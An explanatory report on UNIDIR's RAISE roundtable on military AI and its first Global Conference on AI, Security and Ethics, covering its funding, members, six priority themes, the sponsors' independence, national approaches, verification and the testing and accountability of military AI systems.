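# UNIDIR's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics and the RAISE Roundtable

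## How the roundtable began in 2024 and what it recommended

The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) is an international group of experts who discuss the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in security and defence. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched it in March 2024 in partnership with Microsoft, and its members come from companies, universities, governments and international organisations. The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics is formally an activity of the roundtable, and the group's page on UNIDIR's website, *RAISE*, places it "under the RAISE umbrella". UNIDIR held the first conference in Geneva on 27–28 March 2025 and the second on 18–19 June 2026. The conference is open, while the roundtable's members meet behind closed doors.

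### UNIDIR and the gap it saw

UNIDIR is a small, autonomous research institute inside the UN, founded in 1980. It does not answer to the UN Secretariat and is funded almost entirely by voluntary contributions. Its income in 2025 was $12.7 million, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). Only $786,442 of that, about 6 percent, came from the UN's regular budget, and most of it paid the salaries of the director and the executive officer. The institute had 44 donors that year, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Microsoft gave $250,000, up from $215,000 in 2024. This was about 2 percent of UNIDIR's income, but more than any permanent member except the United Kingdom gave that year. The accounts list money by donor and not by project, so they do not show the cost of RAISE.

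For about a decade before RAISE, states discussed military AI at the UN mainly in expert talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of weapon, and the expert group's mandate covers only LAWS. Software that ranks targets for a commander, plans supplies or sifts intercepted messages is not itself a weapon, so it fell largely outside the discussion. RAISE was nine months old when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on military AI beyond weapon systems, in late 2024. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* dates the widening of the discussion to that resolution.

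The CCW also works by consensus, so a single state can delay a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026 after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" with no settled legal status. The expert group will keep drafting until 2028, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

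Some governments had meanwhile taken up the wider subject outside the UN. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in September 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. At the first summit, the Dutch foreign ministry launched an expert commission, GC REAIM, which published its guidance in *Responsible by Design* (2025). The United States issued a Political Declaration on the military use of AI in November 2023 and invited other states to endorse it. UNIDIR was close to the REAIM process from early on and ran regional consultations for it.

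Governments still called and led these meetings. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a 2024 policy brief, UNIDIR researcher Yasmin Afina and the head of its technology programme, Giacomo Persi Paoli, argue for a different kind of forum. They note that much of the research and money is in the private sector, so governments that write rules without companies and engineers may write rules that nobody can apply. They add that academics and civil society groups supply evidence about legal and humanitarian effects and give the rules some public legitimacy. No standing framework for cooperation on military AI brought these groups together with governments.

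Rivalry between states was the other problem. Afina later told a workshop that UNIDIR wanted to "bridge the conversation when there is none", and named members from China, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025). Unofficial channels already existed, such as the dialogue between American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019, but that dialogue covers only two countries. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025) calls RAISE the UN system's first multistakeholder platform on AI in defence and security.

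### Bellagio and the membership

The first roundtable met in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. Most participants came from industry and research, with a few selected government representatives, according to UNIDIR (2024). Their tasks were to review how armed forces and security agencies were already using AI and to pick the areas in which the group should develop guidance. They focused on the military domain because the Seoul summit was coming and diplomatic interest was high. UNIDIR intended to widen the scope later to national, environmental and human security.

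By September 2026 the group's web page listed 26 members, five more than in May 2025. Fourteen work mainly in universities, think tanks and other research organisations, or as independent researchers. Six come from companies, with two from Microsoft and one each from Cassi AI, Advai, Hitachi and Fujitsu. The Hitachi and Fujitsu members also hold research posts. Four belong to international organisations (UNIDIR, the UN human rights office and the International Committee of the Red Cross), and two work for government ministries, the Dutch foreign ministry and the Kenyan defence ministry.

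China has two listed members, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Russia has one, from the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. All three come from state institutions, but none sits in the group as a negotiator. Pakistan's member works at a strategic studies centre in Islamabad and Singapore's is a fellow at the National University of Singapore; both joined the list after May 2025. India and Japan also have members, as does Ecuador, the only Latin American country represented on the list. No listed member comes from an Arab state, and none works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a large weapons manufacturer such as Lockheed Martin. Some of these gaps may be smaller than the list suggests, because UNIDIR says certain members have chosen not to be named publicly. It adds that taking part implies no particular position on security and defence, which probably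 makes it easier for people from rival states to join.

### The six priority themes

The Bellagio participants settled on six themes, and Afina and Persi Paoli turned them into recommendations in September 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. South Korea and Microsoft supported both the summit and the roundtable.

**Knowledge base.** Governments use the same words for different things. Afina and Persi Paoli think universal definitions are unachievable and that endless argument over them can block progress, as it did in the early years of the CCW talks. They proposed that UNIDIR create two "living" resources and keep them up to date. A lexicon would show how different states and agencies understand terms such as "autonomy", "automation" and "control", and a taxonomy would cover risks, harms and concerns. UNIDIR would then compare the two to find where states already agreed and where an international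 agreement was unlikely.

These are the most concrete promises in the brief, because UNIDIR itself was to carry them out. Neither the lexicon nor the taxonomy seems to have appeared. UNIDIR's list of AI publications, *Artificial intelligence*, includes neither among its entries from March 2025 to April 2026, and the only lexicon in the director's report for 2025 concerns outer space. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) contains a taxonomy of AI risks, but it came out five months before Bellagio and belongs to another project. Others have done parts of the work. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American half of a pair of glossaries from the dialogue with Tsinghua, and in India the RRU Centre for International Law's *Lexicon* records what states in the CCW expert group mean by key terms. A lack of money may be part of the reason UNIDIR has not produced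 its own. Afina and Persi Paoli had asked for seed funding in 2024–2025, and in 2025 UNIDIR's income fell by $1.6 million and it stopped creating new posts.

**Trust-building.** Afina and Persi Paoli separate three kinds of trust:

- Trust in and among states covers the confidence that governments need in one another before they can agree on rules, and the confidence of others that public authorities will handle the technology with care.
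- Trust in the technology means that a system works reliably and predictably, and that it goes on doing so in the military setting for which its makers designed it.
- Trust in people extends from the operator to the commander's intent in using a system, and on to the developers, testers, auditors and vendors behind it.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Testing can justify trust in a system, but it can't show how a rival's commander intends to use it. The brief therefore recommends exchanges of practice and confidence-building measures between states, and joint tabletop exercises between sectors, involving soldiers, diplomats, companies and civil society. It also recommends that states publish national positions on how international law applies to military AI, and that lawyers and engineers translate legal duties into technical requirements. Finally, it calls for "red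 lines" based on evidence rather than exaggerated fear.

A recurring proposal under the data theme concerns the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would break the law. Afina and Persi Paoli want states to repeat that review throughout a system's life, since an AI system can change. They call such systems "ever-learning", especially those built with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program through rewards. That description is a little loose, because a program trained this way does not necessarily keep learning in the field. Software updates, new data and unfamiliar surroundings are still enough to justify repeating the review.

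**The human element.** Diplomats use many phrases for the human role, including "meaningful human control", "human oversight" and humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but they have not agreed on what any of them requires. The brief considers the human role throughout a system's life, not just at the moment of attack. Designers decide what an operator can see and override, training determines whether the operator understands the machine's limits, and commanders may come to rely on it too much. Afina and Persi Paoli call for one study of where people improve or worsen a system's performance and another of how much human supervision the law demands in uses such as targeting. They also propose a global network of scientists to develop affordable test beds and other technical tools. Not every state can afford all of this, so buyers should budget for training and oversight from the start.

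The concern about **data practices** is that a system may learn from data that do not fit the place where soldiers use it. The brief gives the example of societies where carrying a weapon is ordinary. A system that learned elsewhere to treat an armed person as a likely fighter could mark civilians there as targets. Off-the-shelf products raise the same danger when their training data have not been adapted to the buyer's needs. The main recommendations are verifiable standards for the origin and handling of data, a forum in which states and companies can compare methods, and regular human rights assessments in peacetime as well as in war. This theme led to further work in Afina and Grand-Clément's *Bytes and Battles*, which covers data governance in military AI at greater length.

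**Life cycle management.** An AI system's life cycle runs from design and purchase through use to retirement. Many of the problems during use are practical, since armed forces must fit new AI into older equipment without opening it to attack, and need a backup if it fails. Afina and Persi Paoli especially emphasize retirement, which they consider badly neglected. An owner might pass an old system to someone who should not have it, or a second buyer might use it without knowing where and how the first one did. Afina and Persi Paoli recommend purchasing guidelines that state what buyer and seller owe each other, including after the sale, as well as shared procedures for retiring systems and controls on their export.

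**Destabilization.** The last theme is the broadest and the least developed. It covers arms races, the spread of AI tools to armed groups, disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure that depends on AI. Participants did not agree on what drives these dangers, and the authors think that states must first ask what "stability" means. They recommend a study, a standing forum to watch for new risks, and norms for states and companies. They leave the choice between voluntary norms and a treaty to the "appetite" of governments. That is tactful in a group with Russian, Chinese and American members, but it does not settle the question that has divided the CCW for years. They also describe a conflict that is hard to resolve, since tighter limits on technology transfer would keep AI from malicious users but could also keep it from poorer states with a fair claim to it.

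The brief is uneven as a programme of work and more useful as an overview of the subject. For three of the six themes, the first recommendation is an in-depth study. Outside the knowledge base theme, few proposals have an owner and none has a firm deadline.

### Meetings after Bellagio

The second roundtable met in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024, a few days before the REAIM summit there. UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024) lists three aims: to review current approaches to AI in defence, to apply the six themes to real settings, and to agree on a workplan for the months ahead. At the summit, UNIDIR and Microsoft hosted a breakout session on the same themes, which presented the group's ideas to more officials.

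On 24 October 2024, RAISE was presented in New York at a 75-minute side event of the First Committee, the General Assembly committee on disarmament and international security. The event was meant chiefly to introduce RAISE to delegations. UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024) lists among the speakers Michael Karimian of Microsoft, Jamal Mohamed Hassan of the Kenyan defence ministry, a Dutch diplomat and an official of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

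A public workshop followed on 26 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, held that year in Norway. Alexi Drew of the Red Cross gave the most specific account of the life cycle theme, saying that developers should build the laws of war into a system from the outset, testers should check whether it still works outside the place it was made for, and those who field it should make sure users understand its limits. Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval commander, warned from the floor that commanders under pressure may accept an AI system's answer because it confirms what they already believe. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubted that companies would open their algorithms to inspection, since they guard them as intellectual property. She also warned that platforms such as RAISE had trouble finding money.

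No closed roundtable after Seoul is on record. UNIDIR's account of 2025 describes the open conference but mentions no separate meeting of the RAISE members, though a small private session could have gone unannounced. The UN's room schedule for 27 March 2025, the first day of the Geneva conference, lists a *Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (United Nations, 2025). UNIDIR may have planned a third roundtable for that date and opened it to the public, or it may have booked the room under the older name.

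## The first conference, March 2025: organisation, speakers and states' positions

UNIDIR held the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics (AISE25) at the Palais des Nations, the UN's headquarters in Geneva. People elsewhere could watch a livestream and send in questions. In early March UNIDIR (2025) forecast nearly 500 participants in person and online, and it repeated that figure in an article after the event. It later reported to the General Assembly that more than 500 people had attended in Geneva and another 6,000 online, its best attendance up to then. The later count is probably more accurate, although the online figure may include people who watched for only a few minutes.

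### How UNIDIR built the programme

The conference drew mainly on an open call for abstracts, which brought in more than 245 proposals from people of 53 nationalities. Five jurors helped review them: Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan of the Kenyan defence ministry, Calum Inverarity of the Open Data Institute, Michael Karimian of Microsoft and Magdalena Pacholska of the University of Haifa.

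Each of the six RAISE themes had its own session. The first day, which UNIDIR (2025) called the "academic track", covered destabilization, the life cycle and data. The second day, the "policy track", covered the human element, knowledge and trust. The agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025) lists panels, "deep-dives" of about half an hour and "lightning talks" of five or ten minutes. Other authors showed posters outside the room. The agenda does not mark which talks came through the open call and which speakers UNIDIR invited directly.

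In the last session, ambassadors from China, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Pakistan and South Korea discussed trust for 90 minutes. China's ambassador spoke about trust between major powers, with no American or Russian counterpart on the panel. The agenda lists no American officials, and the only Russian speaker came from the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy.

### The records

Full video of both days is on YouTube. The main written record is a set of three reports by Yasmin Afina and Jan Hendrik Mannsperger of UNIDIR, which the institute published in June 2026. They begin a series called AISE Markers, which UNIDIR intends to link each conference to the next. *Benchmark I* covers governance, *Benchmark II* covers technology, and *Benchmark III* covers practical uses and regional views.

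The reports are a good guide to the arguments made in Geneva, and their footnotes attribute most of these to a named speaker, so readers can check them against the video. They are much weaker evidence of agreement, because there was no vote and the summaries include little of what the audience asked or how speakers answered one another. The reports are also selective. *Benchmark I* cites four of the six ambassadors on the trust panel, omitting the French and Italian ones. Afina was summarising an event she had helped to run, as she was the contact person for the conference, spoke on one panel and moderated another.

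### Sponsors, jurors and independence

Microsoft co-sponsored the conference and pays for part of the institute's work on AI. Karimian, one of Microsoft's two staff in RAISE, sat on the jury and on the "Tech Leaders" panel. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, also sponsored the conference. Its chief executive, David Sully, spoke on the same panel, and its head of defence, Ben Fawcett, gave a deep-dive on how technical validation, which is Advai's line of business, can reduce the risks of military AI.

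UNIDIR's *Call for Sponsorships* (2025) was open to states, foundations, companies and individuals, with no minimum contribution. The money was to bring in speakers, particularly from the Global South, and to pay for publicity and publications. UNIDIR promised sponsors public acknowledgement but did not mention speaking slots. Its list of contributions for 2025 has no entry for Advai, so the size of that company's support is unclear.

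All five jurors are on RAISE's member list, so members of the group whose themes framed the conference also helped choose its speakers. Eleven of the 26 people on the 2026 list had a part in the conference programme, though at least one, Singapore's Pak Shun Ng, joined the list after the conference. The UNIDIR programme that ran the conference receives money from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea and Switzerland, so four of the six ambassadors on the trust panel represented its funders. Italy gave UNIDIR $920,408 in 2025, more than three times Microsoft's contribution.

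UNIDIR nevertheless calls RAISE "neutral, trusted and independent", and UNIDIR (2026) described the conference as a platform for "independent, neutral and expert-led dialogue". In its annual review, UNIDIR (2026) argued that global support reinforces its independence. This argument is reasonable for the institute as a whole, which could survive the loss of Microsoft's 2 percent, but less convincing for a single conference with a handful of sponsors. Donors also earmarked all but 7 percent of their 2025 funding.

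UNIDIR adds that the jurors acted in an independent capacity and that its authors' views are not necessarily those of its sponsors. These disclaimers clarify whom the jurors and authors speak for, but they do not remove a conflict of interest. Publishing a rule on when jurors must step aside, and the criteria they used to score abstracts, would do more to address one.

There is no evidence on record that Microsoft or Advai dictated a choice of speaker or softened a report. Sully's remark to the audience that "We see these systems fail all the time", quoted in UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, was unfavourable to the industry. The starting point of the discussion is a more likely source of bias. Afina and Mannsperger write that the question is no longer whether armed forces will use AI but how, and people who accept this will naturally talk about managing the technology rather than forbidding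 it. The agenda lists no speaker from Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of civil society groups campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The conference seems to have drawn no substantial outside criticism, but this is weak evidence that observers were satisfied, because it received little press attention beyond the UN's own news service. *Experts warn about security and ethical aspects of artificial intelligence*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Nhan Dan, is mostly a general article about AI.

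### The Secretary-General's message

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, opened the conference by reading out the *Secretary-General's message to the Inaugural Global Conference on "AI, Security and Ethics"*. In it, António Guterres called recent conflicts "alarming testing grounds" for AI applications that defy international humanitarian law and harm civilians. He wrote that life-and-death situations must never be left to "chance, code, or corporate interest" (the conference had corporate sponsors) and that humans must always keep control over decisions. He also welcomed the UN taking up the subject and promised a report under resolution 79/239.

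In his message, Guterres called for human control in every case, but several later speakers thought the form of human involvement should depend on how AI is used.

### Four national approaches

Afina and Mannsperger present the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China as case studies. Each is based mainly on what one official said, so the case studies describe policy without assessing how well it works.

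Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry gave the most practical account. His ministry's 2023 strategy treats AI as one part of data science, and sometimes the wrong tool for a task. The Goalkeeper gun on Dutch warships, for instance, can shoot at incoming missiles largely by itself using an older kind of optimisation algorithm, which is more reliable for this purpose than an elaborate AI system would be. The strategy names four enablers: computing infrastructure, data governance, knowledge and skills, and a culture in which people use data. Data governance means deciding who is responsible for which data and under what rules. Van der Vlugt said it takes roughly 80 percent of the effort needed to make an AI system work, which seems to be a practitioner's estimate, as the reports cite no measurement. The ministry sets a central framework and leaves each military command responsible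 for its own data.

Culture was the hardest of the four to change, because officers are used to relying on experience and seniority. The ministry runs simulations in which staff compare the decisions they made alone with those they made with AI. It is adopting AI first in logistics and business operations, where its records are in the best order, and will move to intelligence and autonomous systems later. Before the strategy was in place, tens of thousands of its staff had begun using public chatbots that were never meant for sensitive government information, so the ministry developed a language model that runs in isolation from the internet. Van der Vlugt also worried that a ministry has less control over its own systems when private companies own the networks and data centres.

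The **United Arab Emirates** would rather develop technology with a partner than buy it and add safeguards later. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, argued that buying a technology, however good the contract, does not teach the buyer's institutions to use it responsibly. In the UAE's first satellite projects with South Korea, each side shared its existing intellectual property, and they jointly owned the new results. Sharaf also cited a space mission with the University of Colorado Boulder and a nuclear programme built with South Korean and American partners. The UAE works with rival blocs at the same time, within three red lines: its sovereignty, the credibility of its institutions and the trust of its partners.

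None of these examples is a military AI system. The nuclear programme had extensive arrangements for transparency and verification, and AI has nothing comparable. The model also requires states to have enough money and expertise to interest a partner, which many lack.

**Singapore** governs military AI by four principles: systems should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Ng, then at the defence ministry, said that engineers, military planners, lawyers and policy officials helped draw them up, and that they apply throughout a system's life. He objected to training for other governments that covers only risks and sometimes turns into calls for bans. In his view, a state also needs to understand the benefits and reach its own judgment. He would aim such training at policymakers, commanders and diplomats rather than technical specialists, and asked experts to write in a form that audience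 can use.

The objection is partly fair, since a government that hears only warnings cannot weigh a purchase properly. But officials usually hear about the benefits from vendors already, so training that stresses the risks may restore the balance. Singapore's approach may also be hard for its neighbours to copy. Bagus Jatmiko of the Indonesian navy pointed out that more than 60 places separate the most and least advanced Southeast Asian countries in global rankings of AI development.

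**China's** ambassador, Shen Jian, said the central problem was a lack of trust. He expected a kind of technological feudalism and dangers to civilisation if the leading powers develop AI separately, without common rules or knowledge of one another's work. He blamed much of the mistrust on export controls, which China sees as an attempt to contain its development, and on pressure on third countries to restrict technology transfers. When the moderator asked each ambassador for one step that would build trust, Shen proposed clearly defining what counts as national security in controls on high technology.

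Shen advocated two principles. "AI for Good" means that AI should serve humanity and not entrench one power's military superiority, with stricter rules for some military uses than for others. "AI for All" means wide access to the technology, which Shen justified by arguing that gaps in development become gaps in security and can lead to conflict. The second principle appeals to many poorer states. However, Shen's account of mistrust is one-sided. Other governments restrict China's access to chips partly because they cannot see how its armed forces use them, and the summary of Shen's remarks includes no offer to disclose more.

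### Trust and verification

In a five-minute lightning talk, Joon Baek of Columbia University argued that AI does not fit the maxim "trust but verify", which arms control has often followed and under which a state accepts limits because it can check whether its rival keeps to them. Afina and Mannsperger develop the argument at greater length than a five-minute talk would allow, and they cite a 2023 article on the same subject by Afina and Patricia Lewis, so some of the reasoning is probably theirs rather than Baek's.

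Military AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it leaves no equivalent trace. Other countries can detect the tremor from a nuclear test, and any radioactive material it releases, without the tester's permission. Inspectors can also monitor the rare materials and large plants needed to build a bomb. But a drone that behaves intelligently may be running AI, following ordinary software or obeying a distant pilot, and an inspector cannot tell what a hall full of computers is computing by looking at it. To find out, the inspector would need source code, training data and operating logs, all of which armed forces guard closely. Sully, who once worked for the Vienna organisation that monitors nuclear tests, raised the same difficulty, calling the policing of international rules on AI "the bit nobody wants to address".

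AI depends on data, algorithms and computing hardware, and hardware is the easiest to track. Only a few companies make advanced chips, the chips carry serial numbers, and governments already control their export. Data and algorithms are far easier to copy and hide. A count of chips shows at most how much computing a state could do, not whether it is running a weather model or a targeting model, and a small program that recognises vehicles may need very little hardware. Tracking chips is the best available tool for verification, but it is politically difficult because it overlaps with the export controls that Shen named as a cause of mistrust.

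Baek and the two authors conclude that trust must come before verification. This is plausible for the most intrusive inspections, which no government will accept from a state it considers an enemy, but it goes too far as a general rule. States want verification because they do not trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were still adversaries when they agreed in 1987 to let inspectors into each other's missile sites, and every inspection that found nothing wrong gave them a little more reason for confidence. UNIDIR takes a similar view of nuclear weapons, and told the General Assembly that verification has become more important as trust has declined. It is developing "demonstrative verification", which is meant to produce credible evidence of compliance without elaborate treaty clauses.

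That reply suggests that trust and verification can grow together, though it does not solve the technical problem that inspectors cannot count algorithms as they count missiles. Two proposals would require little trust at the outset. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, proposed that states share their methods for assessing risks and testing systems, which would give some indication of how careful they are without exposing the systems themselves. Naveen Kumar Samuel Kori, of the Centre for Public Policy and Good Governance, suggested that India and China set up a joint body for AI problems on their disputed border, where a system that mistook a harmless movement for an attack could start a clash.

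### "Safety", "security" and the US–China talks

Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University warned that assuming China and the United States cannot cooperate may help make it true. She pointed to the two presidents' 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which she partly credited to unofficial talks between scholars. Afina and Mannsperger repeat this, but they cite no account from either government of how the talks affected the agreement. The agreement also included no means of checking compliance.

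The scholars had difficulty with terminology before they discussed policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University explained that a single Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security". In English, safety usually concerns accidents and malfunctions, while security concerns deliberate attacks, so two delegations could agree to work on the subject and mean different things by it. The scholars also understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently. The choice of word may decide whether a limit on autonomous weapons covers a system that follows fixed rules. Xiao considered a shared glossary a precondition for agreement. A glossary would save some time in meetings, but it cannot help where governments keep a term vague on purpose.

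### Who should write the rules

Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy objected to rules that a limited group of states draws up outside the UN, with REAIM as the obvious example. He argued that states that had no part in the drafting have reason and standing to reopen the matter later. He wanted every state with significant military technology to take part, whatever their political differences. Song Si-jin, the South Korean ambassador, defended REAIM as an incubator of ideas that could lead to "gradual norm development".

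Kozyulin had identified a real weakness, and governments voiced similar doubts about REAIM later that year in UNIDIR's regional consultations. But universal membership can lead to deadlock when a forum also works by consensus, as it has in the CCW. The General Assembly, to which every state belongs, partly avoids this problem because it can adopt resolutions by majority vote, although those resolutions are not binding.

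Pakistan's ambassador, Bilal Ahmad, agreed that the main military powers must take part, but he gave equal weight to regional balance and to including countries at different stages of development. Moses Khanyile of Stellenbosch University in South Africa called for data centres and other digital infrastructure in Africa, so that the continent's engineers could help build the technology. Baudouin Ngah Akoh of the UN Development Programme distinguished inclusion from empowerment, by which he meant the ability to assess AI systems independently and to shape the rules for them. Akoh reported that African forces were already using drones, surveillance systems and predictive software against insurgents, while the institutions that should oversee these tools had fallen well behind.

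## What the first conference said about testing, data and human control

Most of the technical talks at AISE25 were about how a government can find out whether a military AI system works, and which decisions people should still make even when it works. Afina and Mannsperger summarise the talks in *Benchmark II* and *Benchmark III*. The talks describe the technology of March 2025, so some remarks about language models are now out of date.

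### Testing

Ben Fawcett of Advai, which sells technical validation, divided it into three kinds of testing. Reliability testing checks whether a system performs as well as its maker claims. Robustness testing checks whether it still performs acceptably on inputs unlike those it learned from. Security testing checks whether it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail.

The maker of a program that picks out tanks in drone footage may claim that it finds 95 percent of them in clear summer images, and a reliability test on similar images may confirm this. The test shows a buyer little about how the program will perform in snow, smoke or a town flattened by shelling. Even a program that copes with snow may fail against an enemy who looks for its weaknesses. If a certain painted pattern hides a tank, the enemy can paint it on every tank, and the 5 percent error rate from the tests will no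 longer apply. A program may also resist every known trick and still find fewer tanks than its maker promised. Each kind of test needs its own methods and specialists, so a single certificate of "validation" can hide a large gap in testing.

Fawcett added that an attacker may only have to make commanders doubt a system, not disable it. That doubt slows decisions they expected to make at machine speed. A false detection can also enter an intelligence assessment and spread through allied networks before anyone notices.

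He objected to leaving all this until the end of development, when there is little time or money left to fix the problems that tests reveal. Bridge engineers apply what they know about loads and materials throughout a project, so the final inspection mostly confirms what they expect. The advice is sound, but the analogy makes AI seem more predictable than it is. Engineers can calculate from theory how a bridge will behave, but there is no comparable theory for predicting how a program that learned from examples will handle an unfamiliar one. Tests of the finished system therefore matter more for AI than for a bridge, and the owner has to repeat them after updates.

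Arnaud Valli of Comand AI, a military software company, raised a problem that none of the three tests solves by itself. Armed forces connect systems from different makers and countries, and nobody can reliably predict how the whole will behave from the properties of the parts. Suppose one program detects vehicles, another ranks them by threat and a third proposes a weapon. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, since one program may correct another's error or treat an uncertain output as certain. Only a test of the whole chain would show the true figure, and with several makers involved, it's unclear who would have to run it.

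### ACTS and the three failures behind it

Alexa Timlick and Simon Polichinel von der Maase developed the Auditable, Controllable, Transparent and Secure framework (ACTS) at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) after an experience with a conflict forecasting system. The system's predictions were measurably accurate, but its intended users did not trust it, and performance figures did not change their minds. The system was probably VIEWS, PRIO's conflict forecasting project, since PRIO's account of the conference singles out the VIEWS team's assessment tools.

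Timlick and von der Maase concluded that users were right not to trust an opaque system unconditionally, however good its record, when nobody knows its weak points. This is persuasive, although users can also reject a forecast for worse reasons, such as disliking its conclusion. The United Nations University (UNU) favours pairing complex models that identify risks with simpler ones that explain them to decision-makers. That would help users, but the simpler model's explanation might not match the real basis of the complex model's forecast.

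The four parts of ACTS are more specific than their names suggest:

- Auditable: developers record data sources, model versions and performance, and keep checking the model after release.
- Controllable: a person can always stop or correct the system, and the organisation holds exercises to test whether its staff would manage to.
- Transparent: users get the information they need in a usable form, much as a car's dashboard shows the speed and leaves out the workings of the engine.
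- Secure: the system fails "loudly", alerting people as soon as something unusual happens.

Fawcett used "security" for resistance to attack, so a system could be secure in his sense and not in PRIO's, or the reverse.

Three failures motivated the framework. Afina and Mannsperger do not name them but give enough detail to identify them. The first, in which hidden automation in an aircraft fatally undermined human judgment, fits the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

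The trading failure happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened. A technician copied new software to seven of eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. The eighth still held an old function, Power Peg, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned it on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept trading without a limit and made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

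Knight had begun installing the software five days before the catastrophe, so there was time to catch the mistake. Afina and Mannsperger write that catastrophe came within 45 minutes of deployment, but the 45 minutes ran from the opening of the market. Before trading began that day, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight also had no procedure for halting the order router. Another part of its system registered that the orders were complete, but the information never reached the router, a small example of the problem Valli described. None of this software was AI, but much of ACTS is ordinary good practice for running any critical software, which is an argument in its favour.

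The health forecast that came out 140 percent too high is almost certainly Google Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate the share of American doctor's visits due to flu-like illness. Its estimate for one week in January 2013 was 10.56 percent, and its error that season exceeded six percentage points, according to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*. The political scientist David Lazer put the overshoot at the season's peak at 130 percent. Google closed the service in 2015 without giving a reason, so lost trust is a plausible but unconfirmed cause. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) found that regular correction with recent official figures would have cut its mean squared error for that season by 80 percent, so the continuous checking that ACTS requires might have saved the service.

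### Requirements, evidence and records

Kerstin Vignard and Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory distinguished two terms that people often treat as synonyms. "Responsible AI" is a set of requirements for a system and for the people who build and use it. "AI assurance" is the process of measuring how far the system meets them and reporting the result. A ministry might require that a targeting aid not mistake ambulances for military vehicles. Assurance would involve testing the aid on suitable images against a maximum error rate. The ministry needs the test to verify that the aid meets the requirement, and without a requirement testers could end up measuring how well a system does something harmful.

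They also preferred "trustworthy" to "trust", which has hundreds of definitions. A trustworthy system, when used correctly, reliably does what it should and doesn't do what it shouldn't. A system is judged trustworthy only for a particular setting, so moving it to a new one requires new evidence. Yuyin Liu of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association cited Project Maven, which the US Defense Department launched in 2017, as an example of such a move. The project reportedly began by adapting a commercial image-recognition algorithm to intelligence work with drones.

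The definition's main strength is that it is measurable, but the words "when people use it correctly" exclude many cases. A tired officer who accepts every suggestion is using the system badly, and a buyer needs to know how often that will happen. PRIO reported after the conference that both terms still lacked clear definitions. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists Vignard and Pinelis again, with a talk on bias in "The Lost in Translation Series".

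Drexx Laggui, of the Philippine government's cybercrime centre, discussed gathering evidence after something has gone wrong. A forensic investigation of a military AI system would start with the purchase documents, then examine the test results, the handling of known faults, the training data and the source code, including any parts that came from outside. Investigators may lack permission to see these records because of secrecy. A large language model can also produce more logs than people can read, so investigators would need other AI systems to sort them.

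According to Afina and Mannsperger, Laggui concluded that accountability requires explainability, meaning that investigators can find out why a system produced a given output. A dashboard of the kind ACTS recommends would not be enough. The claim is right for some questions, such as why a program marked a particular house as a target, but too strong as a general rule. An investigator who finds that a ministry skipped the robustness tests, or that a commander ignored a warning, can assign blame without understanding the model's inner workings. Investigators can also read the reasoning that newer language models write out before they answer, but that text can leave out what actually determined the answer. Access to ordinary records is therefore more urgent, and states could provide some of it by giving independent investigators security clearance.

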